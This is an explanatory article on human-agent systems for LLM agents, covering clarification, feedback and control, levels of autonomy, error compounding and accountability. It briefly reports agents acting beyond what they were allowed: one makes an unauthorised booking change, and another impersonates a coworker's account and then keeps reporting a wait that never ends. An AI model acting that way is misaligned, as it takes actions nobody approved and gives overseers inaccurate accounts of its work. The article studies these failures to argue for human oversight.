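# Human-agent systems: combining human feedback and control with the strengths of LLM agents

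## What is a human-agent system?

In a human-agent system, an agent built on a large language model (LLM) works on a task while a person provides information, feedback or control. The person might be a traveller whose booking the agent is changing, or a programmer who reviews the agent's code before it is used. Researchers build these systems because LLM agents still make mistakes when they work alone, some of them serious, and a person can often supply what the agent lacks.

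### The agent and its loop

A large language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop and connects it to tools, which are other software it can call, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. The model first reads the instruction and drafts a plan. It then writes a tool call, such as a request to look up a booking by its reference number, and the surrounding program executes it. The result, called an observation, comes back as text, which the model reads before choosing its next action. The loop continues until the task is done or the program reaches a step limit. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes planning, memory and tool use as the usual components of such an agent.

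Some tool calls, like the booking lookup, only read data. Others write, which includes changing a reservation, sending a message or moving money. A mistaken read usually wastes a step or two, but a mistaken write can be hard to undo. Much of the work on human-agent systems concerns the moment just before a write.

An autonomous run is a pass through this loop in which no person takes part after the first instruction. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares agents with and without human participation, creates autonomous runs by removing the agent's tools for contacting a person and omitting any mention of people who could help from its instructions.

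### Clarification, feedback and control

Zou and colleagues define LLM-based human-agent systems as interactive frameworks in which people actively provide additional information, feedback or control during interaction with an LLM agent, to improve performance, reliability and safety. The last part of this definition states a purpose, so a system that fails to achieve it, for example because the person only slows the agent down, is still a human-agent system. The purpose also combines claims that need separate evidence: that the person and the agent together do better than the agent alone, that they do better than whichever of them does better alone, and that the arrangement is safer.

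Within the definition, Wu and colleagues distinguish three channels by what the person acts on. Clarification acts on the agent's input. A person supplies missing information or resolves ambiguities and conflicts before the agent commits to a plan or a tool call. Feedback acts on the output, when a person judges, corrects or refines a plan, draft or piece of code that the agent has already produced. Control acts on the agent's actions, which a person can approve, veto, change, stop or take over. The most familiar form of control is an approval gate, where the agent cannot act until a person has agreed.

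The same words can belong to different channels, so Wu and colleagues classify each exchange by its effect, checking first for control and then for feedback. An exchange is control if it settles whether, how or by whom an action is carried out. Otherwise, it is feedback if it evaluates something the agent has produced. The remaining exchanges, which are requests for information and answers to them, are clarification. For example, telling an agent not to send a pending message is control, while telling it that the draft is too informal is feedback. An agent's request that the user log in or sign something is also control, because the user then performs the action. A question about which of two accounts to use is clarification.

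Either the agent or the person can start an exchange. The agent may ask for a missing detail, a review or permission, and the person may volunteer a fact, criticise a draft or stop the work. In HAS-Bench, the agent makes a request by calling a special tool, which works almost like any other tool call. The program pauses the agent, sends the request to the right person, and adds the reply to the agent's memory before resuming the loop.

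Wu and colleagues also write the arrangement down formally, as a single loop with several participants. At step $t$, each active participant $i$ receives an observation

$$o_i^t = \mathcal{O}_i(s_t, h_t, \mathcal{G}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the shared environment (an airline's database, say), $h_t$ is the history of the interaction so far, and $\mathcal{G}$ is a graph that fixes who may communicate with whom and what each participant may see and do. Each active participant then takes an action $a_i^t$, which can be a message, a tool call or something the person does directly. A transition function turns the current state, the history and all of these actions into the next state and the next history. Its result also depends on the graph, on the set $I_t$ of participants active at that step, and on a participation policy, the rules on when and how a person takes part. In an autonomous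 run $I_t$ never includes a person. The notation makes one practical point plain, which is that nobody observes everything. The agent can read the database but not the customer's wishes, and the customer is in the opposite position.

### An example: rebooking a flight

One of the airline tasks in HAS-Bench shows all three channels at work. A traveller has a business-class booking with the reference M05KNL and asks the agent for the cheapest flight on the following day. The traveller wants economy but leaves this out of the first message. (The traveller is a simulated user, a language model playing the customer.)

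In the autonomous run, the agent looks up the booking, asks no questions, keeps the business cabin and writes the change into the airline's system. The run fails both because the cabin is wrong and because nobody authorised the change.

When the traveller can take part, the agent first asks for clarification about the cabin and flights, and learns that the traveller wants economy on flights HAT110 and HAT172. It then presents the itinerary it has found, and the traveller gives feedback by confirming it. Before changing booking M05KNL, the agent asks for authorisation, and the traveller exercises control by granting it. The agent then makes the change, and the new booking is in the right cabin.

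The contrast is partly due to the set-up. Wu and colleagues classify this task under information asymmetry, where the human side has facts that the agent cannot observe or reliably infer. The word "cheapest" suggests economy, but in the autonomous run the agent could not check this or obtain permission, so it could only guess the right cabin and could not make an authorised change at all. The example is therefore more useful for illustrating what each channel does than for measuring the agent's competence.

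It also shows how the channels can back each other up. If the agent had never asked about the cabin, the traveller could still have noticed "business" in the proposed itinerary or, failing that, in the request for authorisation. Each later chance comes after the agent has done more of the work and depends on the traveller reading carefully before saying yes.

A third version of the run gives the traveller even more say. The agent asks three clarifying questions (about the cabin, the flights, and whether Newark or Philadelphia would be acceptable as the airport) and asks the traveller to review the price and the dates. It requests permission twice, once just to read the booking and once to update it. This run also succeeds, but it takes 50 per cent more turns than the previous one to get the same cabin.

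### How much the person does

The three runs fall at different points on a five-step scale of human involvement (agency levels A1 to A5). Zou and colleagues take the scale from a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, which examined what workers want from AI agents and what the technology can do across occupational tasks.

| Level | Name | Who does the work | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
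| A1 | Full automation | The agent, from start to finish | Nothing after the first instruction |
| A2 | Minimal human input | The agent, except at a few key points | Supply a detail, spot-check, approve, deal with an exception |
| A3 | Equal partnership | Both, in repeated back-and-forth | Clarify, criticise drafts, approve or veto protected actions, redirect |
| A4 | Agent-assisted | The person leads and the agent executes | All of the above, plus revise goals and override the agent unprompted |
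| A5 | Human-driven | The person throughout, with the agent drafting, summarising and suggesting | Set the order of work and make the final decisions |

The autonomous rebooking is A1, the successful run with three exchanges is A3, and the longer run is A4. A higher number means only that the person does more. The agent replaces most of the human effort at A1 and A2, while the person keeps a substantial role from A3 upwards. Zou and colleagues suggest that designers use A1 or A2 for routine, well-structured tasks, A3 to A5 for open-ended or creative ones, and A4 or A5 where the work needs specialist knowledge or the stakes are high, as in medicine, finance and law.

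The names of the levels need careful reading. Zou and colleagues describe A3 as a level at which the person and the agent outperform either one alone, but two parties can work as equal partners and still do worse than one of them would have done alone. HAS-Bench drops that condition, so its A3 describes only how the work is organised. Experiments can also test a narrower arrangement than the name suggests. In the A3 "equal partnership" runs of Wu and colleagues, the person, by default, only responds to the agent's requests and cannot start an exchange. For A4, where the person is supposed to lead the work, the part of the study that compares the levels directly adds only a single prepared message that the simulated user sends at a fixed turn.

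### Who works with whom, and when

The rebooking example has one person and one agent, who take strict turns, but other systems involve several agents or several people. In FinArena, a stock prediction system listed in the survey by Zou and colleagues, one investor states a tolerance for risk and several agents work with it. In Attentive Support, also listed there, a robot assists a group of people and can stay silent when its help would disturb them. Most of the systems in the survey's tables involve a single person. With several people, the agent must also work out whom to ask, because knowledge, preferences and authority may lie with different members of the group. The colleague who knows the technical requirement may not be the one who can approve the spending. If the agent asks the wrong person, it gets a useless answer or a permission that person had no authority to give.

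The timing of the interaction varies too. When the parties take turns, a person might outline a plan, the agent carries it out, the person reviews the result, and the agent revises it. When they work in parallel, the agent might stream suggestions while the person is still typing, which requires quick responses and a way to keep their work from conflicting. Some systems, such as live chat, require both parties to be present at once, while others let the agent work through a queue of tickets or respond to comments that someone left the day before.

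In practice, the field has studied only a small part of this space. Zou and colleagues classified 61 papers and found that people and agents took turns in 55 of them, both sides had to reply quickly in 48, and they conversed in ordinary language in 54. They suggest that designers choose turn-taking because it fits the way people think, though a count of papers can't establish designers' reasons. Because findings about human-agent systems come mostly from taking turns in a chat, they may not apply when people and agents work at the same time.

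### Input during a task and feedback in training

Human judgement also helps train the models themselves, especially through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses and mark the ones they prefer. The developer turns many of these preferences into a reward signal and adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces more of what people preferred. This training happens before the model starts on a user's task, and it affects how the model behaves for everyone.

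Input during a task, such as the traveller's answer about the cabin, enters the text that the model reads on its next pass through the loop. It changes what the agent does with this booking but not the model's parameters. RLHF could not have replaced this answer, because raters' general preferences don't include what one traveller wants on a particular day.

The border is somewhat blurred. Zou and colleagues count the rankings used in RLHF as a type of human feedback, and they include systems that collect judgements after a task for later use. One of their examples, a framework called PRELUDE, learns a user's preferences from edits to its drafts, so a correction to one document also informs later ones. Their definition still depends on what people contribute during the interaction. This also distinguishes human-agent systems from older "human-in-the-loop" machine learning, in which people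 typically label data or correct outputs at fixed stages and have little chance to steer the system while it works.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a person and a program should share the initiative is older than language models. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining two approaches that designers had treated as rivals, building better tools for people to operate directly and building software agents to act on people's behalf. His example was LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings. Mutlu's lecture slides on the paper highlight its rule that the software should decide when to step in by weighing the expected benefits of acting against the expected costs, given its uncertainty about what the user wants. A year later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a model of types and levels of automation that divided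 an automated system's work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out). They argued that designers can automate each function to a different degree. Wu and colleagues cite this model as one source of their three channels, along with later work on joint activity, which held that partners need a shared understanding, must monitor and repair each other's progress, and must stay open to each other's direction. LookOut handled one kind of task, and designers who follow the four-function model can decide much of the division of labour in advance. An LLM agent chooses its own next step from whatever tools it has, so people can need to reconsider who should do what at any point in the task.

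## Why involve people at all instead of building more autonomous agents?

An agent that chooses its own next step could, in principle, work without people, and many researchers treat that as the goal. The position paper *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "autonomy-first" mindset and argues that it is premature. It proposes that the field measure progress by how well agents work with people instead of how little they need them.

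### The argument and its premises

Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. LLM agents working alone make things up, struggle with complex or ambiguous tasks, and leave it unclear who is responsible when they cause harm.
2. People can supply what these agents lack.
3. The failures that people prevent cost more than the people do.
4. Researchers and companies should therefore, for now, put collaborative systems before fully autonomous ones.

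The third premise appears only in the authors' replies to objections, but the conclusion depends on it, because a person's help can improve a result and still not be worth the time it takes. The authors limit the conclusion to "for now" because they expect the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves.

The second premise matches each weakness with a human contribution.

| Weakness of the agent alone | What the person contributes | What this changes |
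|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (output that sounds plausible but is fabricated) | Checks facts and corrects errors as they appear | The quality of the work |
| Complex or ambiguous tasks | Answers questions, adds context and expertise, refines the goal | The agent's grasp of the task |
| Unclear accountability | Supervises or intervenes, and answers for the outcome | Who is responsible |

The last row differs from the others because naming a responsible person doesn't by itself make the agent less likely to cause harm, whereas a fact-check can stop an error. Preventing harm and deciding who is responsible for it are separate benefits, and a system can provide one without the other. In their survey, Zou and colleagues describe the third weakness more broadly, as safety and ethical risks that grow with autonomy, and propose human control over the agent's actions to address it.

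All three premises are largely empirical. Researchers can measure how often agents fail, how much people help and what that help requires, and the results can change with each generation of models. The position paper measures none of these. It supports the second premise mostly by listing applications in seven fields, including software development, finance, healthcare and driving. It says that pairing agents with experienced investors in FinArena can improve market prediction and portfolio performance, but gives no figure and no comparison with the agents or the investors alone. Such examples show that people have built these systems and found uses for them, but testing whether the person makes a difference takes a comparison with autonomous runs, as in HAS-Bench.

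### How small errors add up

An agent that is nearly always right at each step can still fail most long tasks. If a task needs $N$ independent steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of them succeed is $p^N$. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is only about 37 per cent ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

Now suppose that a person catches and repairs a share $c$ of the errors before the agent moves on. A step then goes wrong only if the agent errs and the person misses it, so the chance of success becomes

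$$\left(1 - (1-c)(1-p)\right)^N.$$

If the person catches half the errors, each step is in effect 99.5 per cent reliable and the whole task succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Catching nine in ten errors raises the success rate to 90 per cent.

The same relation gives the length of task an agent can manage, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines as the number of steps $H$ at which the agent succeeds at a chosen rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ gives $H = \ln s / \ln p$. At 99 per cent reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. Repairing half the errors doubles that to about 138.

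These figures assume that the person makes no mistakes, that the agent never corrects itself, and that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next. Even rare mistakes by the person matter. In this example, the agent averages one error in 100 steps, so a person who checks every step sees about 99 good steps for each bad one. If that person wrongly changes one good step in 200, the new errors cancel the benefit of catching half of the agent's errors.

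The second assumption makes the unaided agent look worse than it is, because models sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. The third can make the agent look better or worse than it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate on later steps, so one error made the next more likely.

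Measured success rates fall both above and below the simple formula's predictions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks, which predicts 33 per cent on tasks about four times as long ($0.758^4$), but it achieved only 22.2 per cent. The paper attributes this shortfall to an agent's tendency to persist with a wrong tool call or hypothesis. The average across all ten models, however, fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, well above the roughly 34 per cent that the formula predicts from that average. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much harder long tasks are, but they are clearly harder, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) also reports for tasks that depend on long sequences of linked actions.

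*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reaches a similar view, calling the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. If failures follow this pattern, a person may do more good by stepping in once, as the run starts to go wrong, than by repairing scattered small errors. But they would have to recognise that moment, and Chen and colleagues say researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

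### What happens after an error

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never obtained the code or restored the account name. It failed because it kept acting on the mistaken belief that Alex had received the question.

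They also use a simple model to show why recovery matters. At each step, an error-free run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing beyond repair. Without recovery, only about 10 per cent of runs avoid such a failure for 100 steps. That rises to about 60 per cent if a run with an error has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step. The numbers are invented, but the model shows that an error does less harm the sooner someone or something removes it.

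Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The original error typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. The exact counts are uncertain because an LLM annotated the runs and the researchers report no check of its agreement with human annotators. The sample also excludes runs in which an agent caught its error in time and succeeded.

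### Does the help have to come from a person?

A person who could read that evidence might have saved some of these runs, but other remedies might have too. In the chain calculation, halving the agent's own error rate raises success from 37 to 61 per cent, the same gain as having a person catch half the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents a method for correcting errors without a person, which breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces so that each agent can focus on a single step.

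Wang and colleagues also had their annotator assess which safeguards could have observed and reached each fault. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have reached 74 per cent of the failures. Human review would have reached 33 per cent, and the annotator never rated it the most direct remedy. These are opinions about finished runs, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The runs were question-answering and programming tasks in sandboxes (sealed test environments), and no people took part.

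Some of what a person contributes has no substitute. A second agent could check the dates in the rebooking example, but it could not supply the traveller's permission or choice of cabin. The second premise is therefore strongest when the agent lacks a private fact or an authorisation. It is weaker when the agent lacks accuracy, because better models and automated checks could also help with that.

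### Objections in the position paper itself

Zou and colleagues answer four objections to their position, and begin by writing the trade-off as a formula:

$$U = V \cdot S - C_h - C_e.$$

Here $U$ is the system's usefulness, $V$ the value of a completed task, $S$ the share of tasks that succeed, $C_h$ the cost of the people involved, and $C_e$ the cost of errors, including damage to reputation and to society. The best level of human involvement, $h^*$, maximizes $U$. More involvement should raise $S$ and lower $C_e$, but it also raises $C_h$.

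By this formula, a reviewer can be worth paying for on one task but not on another, even if the agent is equally reliable on both. Suppose that a completed task is worth $100 and that a person raises the success rate from 37 to 61 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. That gain is worth $24 per attempt, so checking all 100 steps is worthwhile only if each check costs less than 24 cents. If each failure also does $1,000 of damage, the person prevents another $240 of expected loss per attempt, which raises the limit to $2.64 a check.

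The first objection is that fully autonomous agents save labour, work quickly, scale up without new staff and run day and night. Zou and colleagues reply that such systems keep $C_h$ low but may greatly increase $C_e$. They expect $h^*$ to decline as AI improves, but say that its current limitations still require substantial human participation.

Critics also point out that human feedback can be noisy, biased or wrong, so agents might do better to learn from structured data or by practising against themselves. The authors accept that poor feedback can reduce success, but they reply that even imperfect advice often contains knowledge of the situation that the model lacks, and that an agent without feedback may keep repeating its own biases. The quality of the advice still matters, because in the chain calculation even rare mistakes by the reviewer can cancel the whole gain.

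The remaining objections are that waiting for a person can rule out urgent uses, and that the cost of people's time and training may cancel the savings from automation. Zou and colleagues concede that delay is a problem for some urgent tasks. For other tasks, they suggest letting the agent do many subtasks alone and involving a person only at critical points. They also say that accidents, legal liability and lost trust can cost far more than human supervision.

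These replies are reasonable, but each relies on quantities that the paper doesn't supply. Bringing people in only at critical points requires an agent that can tell which points are critical. Weighing the burden on people against the harm from errors requires measurements of both, and Zou and colleagues complain that evaluations leave people's time and effort "unsystematically quantified". If the burden is large enough and the harm small enough, the formula's best level of human involvement is zero. The paper therefore makes a better case for human involvement in high-stakes work than for putting collaboration before autonomy as a general rule.

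### The ethical case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use a different argument to reach a firmer conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that risks to people rise as users hand over more control. They define five levels by how much the model decides. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between fixed paths; at the third, it picks tools and their inputs; at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

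They examine how benefits and risks change as a system becomes more autonomous, using 14 values that include accuracy, privacy, equity and sustainability. A more autonomous agent may offer more assistance, work more efficiently and produce results better suited to the user, but the risks to privacy, safety and security also grow. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can make purchases more convenient, but it could also empty the account. Developers can limit the damage while they control which code an agent may run, for example by blocking its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may take harmful actions that developers didn't think to block.

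Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example shows that human checking can prevent a catastrophe, but not how often people would catch an LLM agent's errors. The rest of their case is also mainly conceptual. They drew their list of values from product claims, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and reasoned about how greater autonomy would affect each value, but didn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

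Mitchell and colleagues also argue against a narrower class of agents than the position paper does. Zou and colleagues call an agent autonomous if it completes tasks without human intervention, which would include an agent that rebooks a flight alone with a fixed set of tools. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, that agent is one level below full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Their opposition to full autonomy therefore doesn't rule out that agent, although their claim that risk rises with each level of autonomy does count against it.

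The two papers also differ over how long people should stay involved. Zou and colleagues base their case on agents' present weaknesses, so it weakens as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even if artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) might help with problems such as hunger and climate change, because people need to be able to say no when a system departs from their goals. Greater accuracy would make such departures rarer, but it would not give people that ability.

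### Who takes the blame?

Existing law can't hold an agent accountable, and someone harmed by one may not know whether to blame the developer, the software or the company that deployed the agent. Zou and colleagues argue that a human supervisor makes it easier to assign responsibility, because that person can often be "designated the responsible party".

But the designated person may have had little power over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

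One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the plane amid a stream of alarms. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but years of mostly monitoring automated flight had given the two junior pilots little practice for such an emergency. The controls also gave neither of them any feel for what the other was doing, and Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up. American headlines still focused on the pilots. Press coverage of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also stressed operator error, although the control room had no direct display of a critical water level.

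In 2018 a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in automatic braking was off because the car was in Uber's self-driving mode. The safety driver did not brake in time. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

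Elish doesn't claim that every automated system shifts blame in this way. In the 1980s, the faulty Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the story became public. None of Elish's cases involves an LLM agent, and she studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than court decisions. She does argue that these perceptions can influence formal rules.

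The same pattern could arise even with an approval gate. Suppose the agent in the rebooking example had asked the traveller to authorise a change, listing the flights and the price but not the cabin. The traveller might well have said yes, and the record would show that a human approved the wrong booking. Responsibility would seem to rest clearly with the traveller, who had the least information about the change.

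Advocates can draw on the position paper's own guidelines to answer that a moral crumple zone is a sign of bad design, and that the remedy is to give people real control. Zou and colleagues tell designers to define everyone's role in advance, and mention a project-management scheme that separates the people who do the work from those who are accountable for it, consulted about it or merely informed. They also call for continued oversight after deployment, and for infrastructure that traces each action to its source and helps to repair harm. Mitchell and colleagues also want reliable override mechanisms.

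The reply is sound, but much of Elish's objection still holds. Who should fairly be held accountable depends on what the person involved could see and do, so having a person involved does not settle the question. An approver who sees exactly what the agent is about to change, has time to check it and can refuse may fairly share responsibility for the result. A developer or deploying company that provides none of this has a weak case for shifting the blame to the approver.

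## What do a person's answers and corrections give an agent?

A person can tell an agent something it doesn't know, or react to something it has done. An answer is more useful when the agent couldn't have found it some other way.

### What an agent cannot work out for itself

Some of what a task requires exists only in a person's head, or somewhere only that person can reach. Examples include:

- credentials, such as a password, a one-time login code or a card number
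- private preferences, such as whether this traveller would pay more for a direct flight
- unstated constraints, such as an employer's spending limit or a child to collect from school at five
- acceptance criteria, meaning what the person will count as finished work (for a software fix, perhaps that an old feature still works).

A model can't fill these gaps by reasoning better, but access to more information can fill some of them. For example, an agent that reads the traveller's calendar may find the school run there. The survey by Zou and colleagues also lists domain expertise as something people supply, but a later model may have learned that expertise from its training data.

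An agent can always guess, and some guesses are good. Suppose that 70 per cent of travellers who ask for the cheapest flight want economy, and that nothing the agent can see separates them from the rest. Without asking, no agent can pick the right cabin more than 70 per cent of the time. If a task has $m$ missing details that don't depend on each other, and the most common answer to detail $i$ is right with probability $q_i$, the highest success rate that guessing allows is

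$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m.$$

If three details are missing and each has a $q_i$ of 70 per cent, that limit is 34 per cent. A truthful answer about one of them raises its $q_i$ to 1 and the limit to 49 per cent.

### Taking the details out of software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured what answers are worth by removing information from a task and letting the agent ask for it back. They started from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from Python projects, with tests that check whether the agent's change to the code resolves the issue. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a brief summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. The agents then worked under three conditions:

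1. In the full condition, the agent had the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
2. In the hidden condition, it had only the summary and could not ask questions.
3. In the interaction condition, it had only the summary but had to question a simulated user, in at most three exchanges.

The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the original issue, the discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. It answered only from this material, and said it didn't have the information when the answer wasn't there.

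All six models resolved more issues when they asked questions. The largest relative gain was 74 per cent, which would take an agent from 20 resolved issues in every 100 to about 35. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the newest models in the study, reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had when given full details. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80 per cent of theirs, DeepSeek-V2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent. None fully made up for the missing detail. Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it asked questions, averaging 75 compared with 65 without them.

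The benefit depended partly on what the agent asked. Llama tended to ask broad questions. In one case it asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the user had nothing to offer. On another issue, Sonnet 3.5 asked which method was failing, and the user named it. The two Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked questions straight away and needed about six per issue to get roughly as much new information as Sonnet 4 got from four.

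Some answers only saved the agent a search. An agent can find a faulty file by searching the code, but it may not be able to find out there what behaviour the user expects. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60 per cent of issues when it had asked for and received file locations, and 38 per cent when it had not. For Sonnet 4 the figures were 67 and 61 per cent. The smaller gap for Sonnet 4 would make sense if better models need less help with things they can look up. However, the agents chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

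Agents also differed in how well they used what they learned. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from users, but Sonnet resolved about 40 per cent of issues and Haiku about 27 per cent. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched the code for a file even after the user had given its location.

Several design features affect the size of these gains. The summaries are vaguer than many incomplete issues from real users, which often still contain some code or an error message, so answers had more missing information to restore. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. On the other hand, the models' training data may have included some of these public issues, which would help the models in the hidden condition and make answers look less valuable. The instructions also required the models to ask questions, because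 most of them rarely did when questions were optional.

### Preferences that come out bit by bit

People who report a bug can often say what they want fixed, but people planning a trip may not yet know everything they want, and may only hint at the preferences they do have. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the travel-planning tasks in *UserBench* around this kind of conversation.

A simulated user begins by giving the basic facts of the trip and the bookings it requires, such as a flight and a hotel. The user reveals a preference when the agent asks about something relevant. If the conversation goes several turns without progress, the program reveals one at random. Either way, the user expresses the preference indirectly, for example by mentioning a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit instead of asking for direct flights. The agent searches a prepared database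 in which, for each booking, a few options satisfy every preference and about 15 others either violate one or don't fit the request at all.

When the 11 models could recommend only one option per booking, their answers matched all of the user's preferences about 20 per cent of the time on average. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences through its own questions, at 26 per cent, and learned another 8 per cent that the program revealed unprompted.

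Asking better questions would not have been enough to find suitable options. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered more preferences than any other model but found a suitable option for only 32 per cent of bookings, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o. When Qian and colleagues let the models recommend several options and counted the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1 because it covered more of the options, even though the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27 to 15 per cent. Longer conversations didn't reliably help either, as many became repetitive or went off topic.

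The models did worst when a single choice had to satisfy several preferences. Their scores fell as the number of preferences per booking rose, and they handled the same number of preferences better when it was spread over more bookings. This is consistent with the calculation for guessing, since a guessed hotel is much less likely to meet four unknown preferences than two.

A real traveller can answer an agent's question about stopovers with "direct flights only", but UserBench's user never answers so directly. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current agent would satisfy a real customer. The more lasting result is the gap between hearing a preference and acting on it. This gap also appeared in the software tasks, where the simulated user answered plainly.

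### Four kinds of feedback on one draft

Once the agent has produced something, a person can react to it. Zou and colleagues' survey divides human feedback into four types. Suppose that the manager of a winter night shelter asks an agent to draft a report for the charity's trustees. She could respond to the draft in any of these ways:

| Type | What the manager does | What the agent can learn | Effort for the manager |
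|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Rates the draft 2 out of 5, or prefers another version | The draft is poor, but not why | Little, once she has read it |
| Corrective | Changes "4,100 nights" to "1,400 nights" and rewrites the opening | Exactly what those passages should contain | High, because she does part of the work |
| Guidance | Explains that the trustees must decide whether to reopen, so costs should come first | A reason that applies to the whole draft | Moderate, because she must know what she wants and express it |
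| Implicit | Copies only the cost table into an email and closes the draft | A possible preference, open to several readings | None beyond her own work |

In general, the feedback that takes a person the least effort to give is also the hardest for the agent to interpret. A five-point rating has only five possible values, and the draft could have received its 2 for many different reasons. The manager's edits are much more specific, but the agent still has to infer her reasons to apply the lesson to other work. It can't tell from the new opening alone whether she disliked the old one's tone, length or choice of facts. Implicit feedback is the most ambiguous. She may have copied only the table because the rest was bad, or because she was replying to a question about costs.

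The survey uses "feedback" more broadly than Wu and colleagues do in HAS-Bench. Its guidance type includes instructions given before the agent has produced anything, which Wu and colleagues would call clarification. Its implicit type includes cases where the person takes over and acts directly, which they would call control. The four types are best read as describing how much effort each kind of input takes and what information it gives the agent.

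### How much of the work, and at what point

Feedback also varies in how much of the work it covers. A manager can quickly give a single judgement on the whole report, but the agent must then work out which parts deserved the praise or blame, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A comment on one paragraph avoids this problem, but the manager must go through the draft to find the paragraph.

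Comments on specific parts are especially useful in programming, where one faulty line can break an otherwise good program. In 2025 Miao and colleagues introduced RECODE-H, a benchmark in which an agent develops research code with interactive human feedback. The survey by Zou and colleagues classifies the feedback in RECODE-H as corrections and guidance on particular segments, given during the task.

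The value of a comment depends on when the manager makes it. If she sees an outline before the agent starts writing, she can prevent wasted work by asking for costs to come first, though she has to know she wants this before there is any text to react to. If she comments after the first few pages, the agent can still change course, but the software has to alert her at the right moment and she has to be free to reply. Comments on the finished report don't interrupt anyone. However, if the report has already gone to the trustees, those comments can only improve the next one, and only if the system saves them.

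### Feedback in the current context

The simplest way to use a person's comment is to add it to the agent's context, the text given to the model on each pass through its loop. The comment takes effect on the next pass and requires no training. According to Zou and colleagues' survey, prompting methods like this are the most widely used.

The effect lasts only while the comment remains in the context. A new conversation starts without it, and in a long conversation the program may cut or condense older text to make room. According to the survey, these methods are also sensitive to how developers word the instructions, and little learning carries over between sessions.

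A comment can also fail while it is still in the model's context, because earlier steps may have produced work that no longer fits the request. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. Partway through each task, the user adds a requirement, revises a mistaken detail or retracts an unnecessary one. These messages supply information about the task, so they are closer to clarification than to a review of a draft, but they enter the context in the same way as review comments.

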